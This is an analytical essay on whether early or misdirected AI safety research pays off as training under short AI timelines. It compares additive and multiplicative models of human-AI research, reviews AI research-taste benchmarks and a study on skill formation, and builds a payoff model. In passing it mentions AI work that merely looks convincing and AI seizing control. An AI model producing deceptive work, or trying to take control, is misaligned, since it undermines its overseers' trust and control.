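Short timelines reduce the value of training in either case. Someone who needs a year to become useful and has two years before AI overtakes them gets one productive year, while someone with ten years gets nine. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that longer timelines leave more time to build up resources, and that direct work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage when timelines are short. This could change if skilled people direct large numbers of AI researchers, since a small improvement in their judgement would then affect far more work.

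### What data would show a training effect

The MATS alumni survey comes closest to measuring what people gain. According to Longterm Wiki, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 8% said that MATS had made the quality of their publication "much higher". More than 60% had met a research collaborator. The programme seems to do more to get people started and introduce them to one another than to improve their skills. But respondents were estimating what would have happened without MATS, and rejected applicants might have given similar answers about whatever they did instead.

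A better study would start from a line of work that the field has abandoned or cut back, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the value of the skills people gained from the value of their results. Researchers could recruit people who worked mainly on autoencoders before 2025, people with as much experience of another interpretability method, and newcomers of similar ability who had been working outside AI safety. All three groups would have several weeks to work on the same unfamiliar problem with the same AI tools. Judges would score the work without knowing which group each person was in.

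If the autoencoder researchers did better than the newcomers, their earlier work on a disappointing method would have left them with useful skill. Comparing them with the researchers who had other experience would show how much they had lost by training on that method. A second round six months later would test whether the newcomers had caught up, which is the main uncertainty in Bergal's claim about fast learning.

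The study should also try to recruit people who worked on autoencoders and then left AI safety. Without them, selective attrition could make the autoencoder group look better trained than it was.

Such a study would need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between them, and about 250 in each to detect a gap half that size. Interpretability may now have enough researchers for the smaller study. The early theoretical programmes probably never had 63 people each, so it may be impossible to determine statistically what people learned from them.

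## How long human research skill will matter as AI does more research

Research skill is valuable only while someone uses it. Ord assumed that people would have decades to use what they learned, but newcomers to AI safety may now have only a few years. But skill could be worth more in each of those years if one experienced person can direct a large amount of AI work. Which effect is bigger depends on how human and AI research combine.

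### Adding or multiplying

Some people in AI safety think research done now hardly matters, because most of the important work will happen at "crunch time", the last period before extremely capable AI, when AI systems will do most of it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, points out that this view relies on an additive model. Solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, AI does more, and only the total counts:

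output = H + A

where H is human research and A is AI research. Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people become managers of AI systems, much as a professor manages graduate students. The main limit is then how well people can direct the AI's work and judge what it produces:

output = H × A

Suppose a researcher's own output is one unit a year, and practice raises it to 1.2.

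| AI's output (A) | Gain from practice if outputs add | Gain from practice if outputs multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 units (10%) | 0.2 units (20%) |
| 10 | 0.2 units (1.8%) | 2 units (20%) |
| 100 | 0.2 units (0.2%) | 20 units (20%) |

In the additive model, AI's output soon becomes much larger than the gain from practice. In the multiplicative model, the gain grows with AI's output, which is why Gietelink Oldenziel writes that experience built today is "worth 10x tomorrow", though the tenfold figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

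Gietelink Oldenziel calls both models highly simplified, and neither can be literally true. If human and AI outputs multiplied, a person with no research skill would get nothing from AI, yet AI agents already finish some research tasks without help. If the outputs added, an expert would get no more from the same AI system than a beginner would.

In the additive model, a year on the wrong problem produces no useful results and little useful skill, whereas in the multiplicative model it still builds useful skill, even if the results are worthless. One commenter asked whether current safety research is therefore more about training researchers than about its findings. Gietelink Oldenziel had not meant that but accepted it as a valid reading, and thought both the training and the findings were significant.

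Another commenter found language models useful only on subjects they almost knew already, because then they could recognise a wrong answer and tell whether a citation was relevant. If this is typical, how much researchers gain from AI depends largely on their knowledge of the particular subject. That kind of knowledge probably transfers worst to a new topic, so a year spent on the wrong problem would do less to help a researcher use AI well than a year spent on the right one.

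### How long supervision stays the limit

A participant in the same discussion doubted that supervision would hold research back for long. They compared two ways to prepare for crunch time. One is to study a problem yourself so that you can supervise AI systems working on it. The other is to work on scalable oversight, which means methods for controlling AI systems that may be more capable than the people checking them, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having AI systems debate each other. They expected the second to help more, because a lab without good oversight can't safely use its most powerful models at all. Better oversight would also help researchers working on other problems.

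Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, so it means little to claim that better oversight lets a lab use stronger models at the same risk. The participant answered that a lab only has to compare specific plans, and could ask whether its safety team is equally worried about each.

This exchange is mostly about which research to do, and people who work on oversight gain experience too. For training, the important claim is the forecast that supervisors will soon stop being scarce. Even if that forecast is right, a short period of scarcity could be enough to make training worthwhile, provided the researcher finishes training before it ends. If a researcher produces one unit of research a year alone and ten when supervising AI, a 20% improvement from practice adds two units in one year of supervising, as much as it would add in ten years of working alone.

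### Choosing and interpreting experiments

How long human research skill will matter depends on which research skills AI systems already have. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI systems on research taste, a skill many people expected AI to take longer to acquire. The paper divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two.

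Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks each set a fixed problem in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The participant, a person or an AI model, described experiments in words. A separate AI coder, the same one for every participant, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a chip for training AI models) and reported the results. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best of their attempts set the standard for that task.

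The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

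Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. At that pace, it grows by 20% in about 24 days. A researcher who spent several years becoming 20% better at choosing experiments would not keep that advantage for long.

The quality of the models' final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, a 20% improvement takes nearly four months. Models have mostly become faster at reaching the experts' level, with slower progress in going far beyond it.

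The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. People can learn this judgment on almost any topic, even a misdirected one, and it seems to be one of the more durable parts of experimental taste for now.

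TasteVal's tasks are also unusual in that each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts also never attempted the harder versions, so their performance might have fallen too.

Originality doesn't seem to have given the experts an advantage here. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions had none either. Perhaps 40 hours of chip time leaves little room for invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) still describes agents' poor performance on open-ended problems as an unresolved bottleneck, but doesn't settle whether AI must overcome it to automate research.

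### What agents finish unaided

Tests like TasteVal use artificial tasks, but OpenAI has published figures on the work its researchers hand to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The figures are from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

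Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from people getting better at choosing what to hand over. That would be a new kind of learning by doing, and it could be useful for any research topic.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Watching training runs for faults is a common job for junior researchers, so this skill is losing value quickly, while skill in difficult engineering is holding its value better.

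While agents fail this often, spotting their failures is a valuable skill. Suppose agents get 46 of every 100 tasks right, and a supervisor accepts all the correct results. If the supervisor is a beginner who catches half of the 54 failures, 63% of the accepted work will be correct. If the supervisor is an expert who catches 90%, 89% will be correct. If the agents got 95 of every 100 tasks right, the figures would be 97% and 99%. Better agents therefore make this skill less valuable on each task, although the remaining errors may be harder to find and more harmful.

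People still directed most of the work earlier in the year. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share is weak evidence about agents' planning ability, since a decision about what to work on may take one sentence and the code for it thousands of lines. Researchers may also prefer to make such decisions themselves.

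OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who criticised the research judgement of AI agents. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's main models, they credited those ideas to people, but they thought that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

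### Judging which research is worth doing

Picking problems, the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out, is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer for years. Instead of waiting, Anthropic tested whether AI models agree with experienced safety researchers. Its TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The company kept pairs on which human judges tended to agree, and estimated that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

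With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a model's score is about ten percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish a model that matches people from one that agrees with the researchers only 70% of the time. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement rather than success, so if safety researchers share a mistaken idea of what matters, a model could score well by sharing it.

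People probably still have an advantage in choosing problems, as the complaints of OpenAI's researchers suggest, but the evidence is thin.

### Empirical and conceptual safety research

Human supervision should matter longest where results are hardest to check. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work that looks like normal science from work that is more conceptual. Measuring whether a new training method makes a model more honest would be the first kind, and arguing about whether an AI system much more capable than people would keep the goals it had in training would be the second.

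Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science and experiments can expose mistakes. Developers can also train a model directly on the signal they use to evaluate its research. For conceptual alignment research, the main check is that "humans think about it", which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak. People already disagree about which alignment research is good, and because the field is young, there are few examples and experts to provide training data.

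Quick checks help catch errors in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. An equally serious flaw in a conceptual argument might go unnoticed for years.

Judging an AI system's conceptual work may take more knowledge of the subject than judging a trusted colleague's. Carlsmith argues that people rarely judge a colleague's work by its content alone, since they usually also have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research. They have much less evidence of this for an AI system, which may have learned to produce work that merely looks convincing.

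Human supervision could also remain useful after AI systems match the best experts. Carlsmith argues that the safety of such systems, and even of much better ones, might still depend partly on people. That conflicts somewhat with the forecast that supervisors will soon stop being the bottleneck. But Carlsmith adds that people could avoid slowing the work by letting it proceed and stepping in only when they find a problem.

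The human advantage in conceptual judgement may also be temporary. Carlsmith proposes using large numbers of automated empirical researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating AI's work, which would make conceptual research easier to automate. If that succeeds, experienced people could be essential for only a fairly short time.

Prompt, reliable feedback helps people learn and helps developers train AI, so practice is most effective for the skills that AI is likely to acquire first. Conceptual judgement should keep its value for longer, but researchers get the least reliable feedback on it. This weakens the argument that early work is useful as training.

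### Whether people learn when AI does the work

Newcomers today also practise differently from earlier researchers, since an AI assistant can do much of the work that used to teach beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this by giving 52 mostly junior programmers short tasks with a Python library they did not know. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

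The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. The people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug.

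How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who let it write all the code or repeatedly asked it to fix their bugs tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it had written, typically scored 65% or more, about as well as the group without AI. However, the participants chose their own way of working, and curious people may ask more questions and also learn more from any method. Each pattern also had only a handful of people.

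The result is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise AI well, because supervisors need to find errors. But a programming library is much simpler than a research field, and a quiz on the same day can't show what people remember a year later. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* (2026) describes a field report in which agents updated old scientific programs, and much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results. Beginners may be losing the practice that would teach them to verify results just as verification becomes a larger part of the job.

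According to OpenAI's September report, several teams there held sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers surely save time this way, but the less experienced ones may also have been learning from the sessions.

AI could also speed up learning, because research taste depends on seeing the results of many choices, and a researcher with agents can run far more experiments in a year than one without. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than the year before. Someone who sees the results of 200 experiments a year instead of 20 should learn more quickly what tends to work.

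This probably requires the researcher to commit to a prediction before seeing each result. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, though the difference could be due to chance. A person can do the same with little effort and then compare their predictions with the AI's.

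### Practising now or waiting

If the additive model is right, practice is valuable only for research that people can finish before AI's output dwarfs theirs. They should do work whose results matter soon or that AI can't easily replace, such as recruiting people or influencing policy. They lose almost nothing by waiting to see which research problem matters, and training on one that may not matter is hardly worth it.

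In the multiplicative model, waiting to learn a skill can greatly reduce the value gained from it. Suppose skilled supervisors will matter for three more years, and a newcomer needs one year to become useful. A person who starts now gets two years of use from the skill, while one who waits a year for the right problem to become clear gets only one. The second person would have to be twice as effective to make up for this. Knowing the right subject could make that much difference in a conceptual field, where a supervisor has to recognise a bad argument, but probably not for general skills like spotting an unreliable result.

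On present evidence, the additive model fits tasks that agents finish reliably without help, such as checking training runs. The multiplicative model better fits choosing problems and judging results, at least for the next few years. A newcomer who wants skills that last should therefore spend less time learning to write routine code and more on predicting results, checking AI's work and diagnosing its mistakes. They can start on whichever problem gives them good feedback, but they should move to the problem they care about as early as they can, because they will need to know the subject to supervise AI.

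Someone who expects human supervision to stop mattering within about a year has little reason to start training as a researcher. An experienced researcher who expects the same has a strong reason to use their skill now, on oversight or on a problem that AI can't yet handle, rather than spend the year improving it.

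## A worked estimate of what a misdirected year is worth

The value of a misdirected year depends on what it taught, how well the skill carries over, and how long the researcher can use it. A simple model can combine these quantities. Its inputs are illustrative, so it is more useful for finding which inputs matter than for forecasting anyone's career.

### The model

The unit of value is the on-target researcher-year, meaning what a researcher achieves in one year of work on a problem that matters. A misdirected year produces no useful results, so its whole value lies in the skill the researcher takes away. The model has five inputs:

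- g is the proportion by which a year of research raises the researcher's later output on the same topic.
- τ is transfer, the share of that gain that remains useful on another topic.
- δ is the share of the remaining gain that fades each year.
- H is the number of years for which the researcher uses the skill.
- w is the weight on each later year's gain. It is 1 if later work is worth the same as work today, more than 1 if AI multiplies what a skilled person can do, and 0 if human skill no longer matters.

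The gain is worth gτw in the first year after the project, gτw(1 − δ) in the second, and so on. Over H years, this adds up to

skill payoff = g τ w [1 − (1 − δ)^H] / δ

Suppose g is 0.10, τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.10. The researcher becomes 10% more productive on the old topic and 5% more productive on a new one. With w at 1, the skill is worth 0.05 researcher-years in the first year and 0.045 in the second. After ten years the total is 0.33, or about four months of on-target work. The total can't exceed 0.5, however long the career.

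A year on a well-chosen problem teaches skill too, and all of that skill stays useful, so τ is 1. The year also produces direct results, which are worth 1 by definition.

| Case | Skill from a misdirected year | Skill from a well-aimed year | Well-aimed year including results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of use, w = 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Two years of use, w = 1 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Two years of use, w = 10 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
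| Human skill stops mattering | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third case, where AI multiplies skill tenfold, a misdirected year is worth almost as much as the results of a year of on-target research. But a researcher who chose well would have had 2.9 researcher-years, so the poor choice still loses about 1.95, compared with 1.32 in the ten-year case. A high w increases both the value of training and the loss from training on the wrong thing.

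### The best alternative use of the year

Few people could have picked the right problem instead, so the 0.33 is worth having only if it beats realistic alternatives such as study, a paid job or recruiting.

A year of study might raise output by the same 10%, but the transfer would be 0.8 if the researcher chose general subjects such as statistics. Over ten years it would be worth 0.52 researcher-years, so misdirected research would be the worse choice unless it taught much more than study. Recruiting could be worth far more than either. An organiser who spends a year persuading one extra person to do four years of on-target research adds 4 researcher-years, about twelve times the value of the misdirected project. Ord thought it plausible that early work on growth or on setting a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He also argued that general-purpose resources, such as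 money, influence and supporters, suffer least from nearsightedness because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter.

These comparisons assume the person is equally good at each activity. A shy programmer may recruit nobody in a year, and someone who finds study unbearable may learn little from it.

The value of 1 for direct results may also be too low. A participant in the discussion of the additive and multiplicative models suggested working on problems that are hard for AI to speed up now but that a few years of effort could make easy to speed up. AI would then multiply the results of that work as well as the researcher's skill, which would widen the gap between a well-aimed year and a misdirected one.

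### How much a year teaches

Physicists' publication records give a rough idea of g. The growth in output that Sinatra and colleagues found implies that papers per year rise by 11% to 21% between the fifth and sixth years of a career, but by only 3% to 5% between the twentieth and twenty-first.

A g of 0.10 is therefore reasonable early in a career but too high for a veteran. If g is 0.03, the ten-year gain from a misdirected year falls to about 0.10. Even the early-career figure probably overstates learning, because senior physicists run larger groups. Biomedical scientists also improved slowly. Yu and colleagues found that the same person produced about 1.7 more publications at 21 to 25 years of experience than at the start, or less than 0.1 more for each added year.

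Under the constant-odds rule, the part of g that comes from better papers is close to zero, but the part that comes from speed could be larger. If half of a 10% rise in papers per year came from having more students, g would be 0.05 and the ten-year payoff would be 0.16.

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) suggests that quality may improve with experience of a particular topic. Alnor analysed nearly a million biomedical papers and measured how much earlier work each team's members had done on the paper's topic. The strictest test compared papers that exactly the same team had published in the same year. A paper had about twice the odds of reaching the top 5% if the team's experience of its topic was one standard deviation above average rather than one below, which is roughly a tenfold difference in experience.

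Alnor's estimate implies that the odds rise by about 24% each time a team's experience of the topic doubles. If a team works on a topic at a steady rate, its second year raises the odds by 24% and its eleventh by only 3%. This is close to an experience curve, but it needn't contradict the constant-odds rule. Scientists who keep changing topics could repeatedly gain and lose this experience, which would leave their odds flat over a career.

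Some of the effect may not come from learning, though. Readers may know the team better for its work on its home topic, and people may save their best ideas for the subject they care about most.

### How much carries over and how fast it fades

If quality improves mainly with topic-specific experience, τ could be low. Alnor's results also suggest that work on other subjects did not improve the quality of the next paper. Among teams with equal experience of the topic, the odds of a hit were about 11% lower for each doubling of total publications. But this compares different teams, and those that publish a great deal may produce more routine papers.

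The estimate from factories is higher. Benkard estimated in *Learning and Forgetting* that about 70% of production tasks overlapped between two versions of the TriStar built in the same plants, and treated this as an upper limit for transfer between different aircraft. A τ of 0.5 for research is a guess. It would be too high for knowledge of a literature and possibly too low for programming.

Estimates of forgetting vary even more. Benkard found that Lockheed kept only 61% of its existing experience over a year. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* examined seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm, whose work is closer to research than assembly-line work is, and found virtually no loss. Thompson (2007) went back to original records of American wartime shipbuilding and concluded that forgetting there was much smaller than economists had reported,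 and might be zero.

Strikes offer another check on forgetting, because production workers stop practising. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem*, costs at two aircraft makers rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line, which preserved the knowledge.

With Lockheed's rate of forgetting, the ten-year payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.13. With no forgetting, it rises to 0.50. Over two years, going from Lockheed's rate to no forgetting raises the payoff only from 0.08 to 0.10, so δ matters little to people who expect to use their skill briefly. These estimates of forgetting are all for firms, which lose experience when staff leave. Benkard thought an individual's skills were unlikely to fade nearly as fast as Lockheed's did, so 10% a year may be too high for one person.

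A steady rate also leaves out sudden changes in the field. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, which began in 2012 when a neural network called AlexNet did far better than expected at recognising images. Afterwards, each extra ten points of similarity between a researcher's new and earlier papers, on a scale of 100, was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower.

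That is a modest penalty, and it was near zero until 2015, so old expertise seems to have lost value over several years. Bao and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, but researchers chose whether to change, and those who did may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. If, three years after the misdirected project, a larger shift in the field halved the value of what the researcher had learned, the ten-year payoff would fall from 0.33 to 0.23.

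### How long the skill is useful, and for how much

Nobody knows H, since it depends on when AI overtakes human researchers. In an interview that the podcast host Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. Others plan for about two years. Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends planning around the uncertainty instead of picking a date. A researcher who thinks zero, two and ten years of use are equally likely can calculate the payoff for each and take the average. The result is 0.14, a little below the 0.17 they would get by assuming four years, the average of the three, because later years add less than earlier ones.

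The weight w is the least known input. The evidence allows anything from zero to ten or more, and the payoff rises in proportion to it. The tenfold figure is only illustrative, though some people in AI safety have recently come to find speed-ups of that size more plausible. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* retracts its writer's earlier view that making safety research ten times as fast would need AI so capable that it might well seize control. The writer changed position because people testing their ideas waste a great deal of effort on tasks that moderately capable agents could do. The post still treats good ideas as the main bottleneck, which would make w high for researchers who have them and low for researchers whose skill is in running the tests.

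A large w could also multiply bad habits. One commenter on the additive and multiplicative models said that language models multiply competence and that some people's competence is negative. If a misdirected year left someone's judgement 2% worse, and half of that carried over, they would lose 0.19 researcher-years over two years of directing AI at a weight of 10, which is twice the benefit in the ordinary two-year case.

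Transfer, τ, has the least evidence behind it of any input except w. We could in principle estimate τ from past careers, but no past data can settle w.

### Choosing work when the target is uncertain

Before a project starts, the researcher knows only that it has some chance, p, of being well aimed. Write S for w[1 − (1 − δ)^H] / δ, the total value of a lasting skill. The project's expected value is then

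p + g S [p + (1 − p) τ]

The first term is the expected value of the results and the second is the expected value of the skill. For example, one project pursues a deep question with a 30% chance of mattering, but feedback is slow and the knowledge is specialised, so g is 0.05 and τ is 0.3. The other is a series of quick experiments with a 10% chance of mattering, a g of 0.15 and a τ of 0.7.

| Case | Deep question | Quick experiments |
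|---|---|---|
| Ten years of use, w = 1 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Two years of use, w = 1 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Two years of use, w = 10 | 0.78 | 2.18 |
| Human skill stops mattering | 0.30 | 0.10 |

People who expect their skill to be valuable should be willing to accept a lower chance that their work will matter in return for better training. If they expect the skill to lose its value soon, they should work on whatever is most likely to matter, regardless of how much they would learn from it.

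Quick feedback raises g, which suits the first group, but it may also shorten H. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insight. The forecast took about a week, and its writer asks readers to take it lightly. If it is right, work with clearer feedback could also speed up first within safety research. A quick-feedback skill with a g of 0.15 that lasts two years is worth slightly less than a slow one with a g of 0.05 that lasts ten. The best practice therefore gives quick feedback on judgement, such as predicting whether a result will replicate.

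General methods raise τ, but a method can be useful on many problems and still go out of date. Deep learning displaced statistical methods that had been useful on many problems, but the principles of a fair comparison were as useful after 2012 as before.

Being able to change topic quickly matters most when time is short. If the change takes a year in which the old skill is of no use, the ten-year payoff drops by about 15%, from 0.33 to 0.28, but the two-year payoff drops by more than half, from 0.095 to 0.045. Contacts in the new field can shorten the move. Xiang and colleagues found suggestive evidence that PhD applicants from another field faced a disadvantage in admissions that was about three quarters smaller if they had a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new one. Bao and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers who had done well before 2012, or who belonged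 to established teams, adapted more slowly, so success and settled teams may lengthen the move. A newcomer on an uncertain project could work with at least one person from a neighbouring topic, and decide at the start what result would make them leave.
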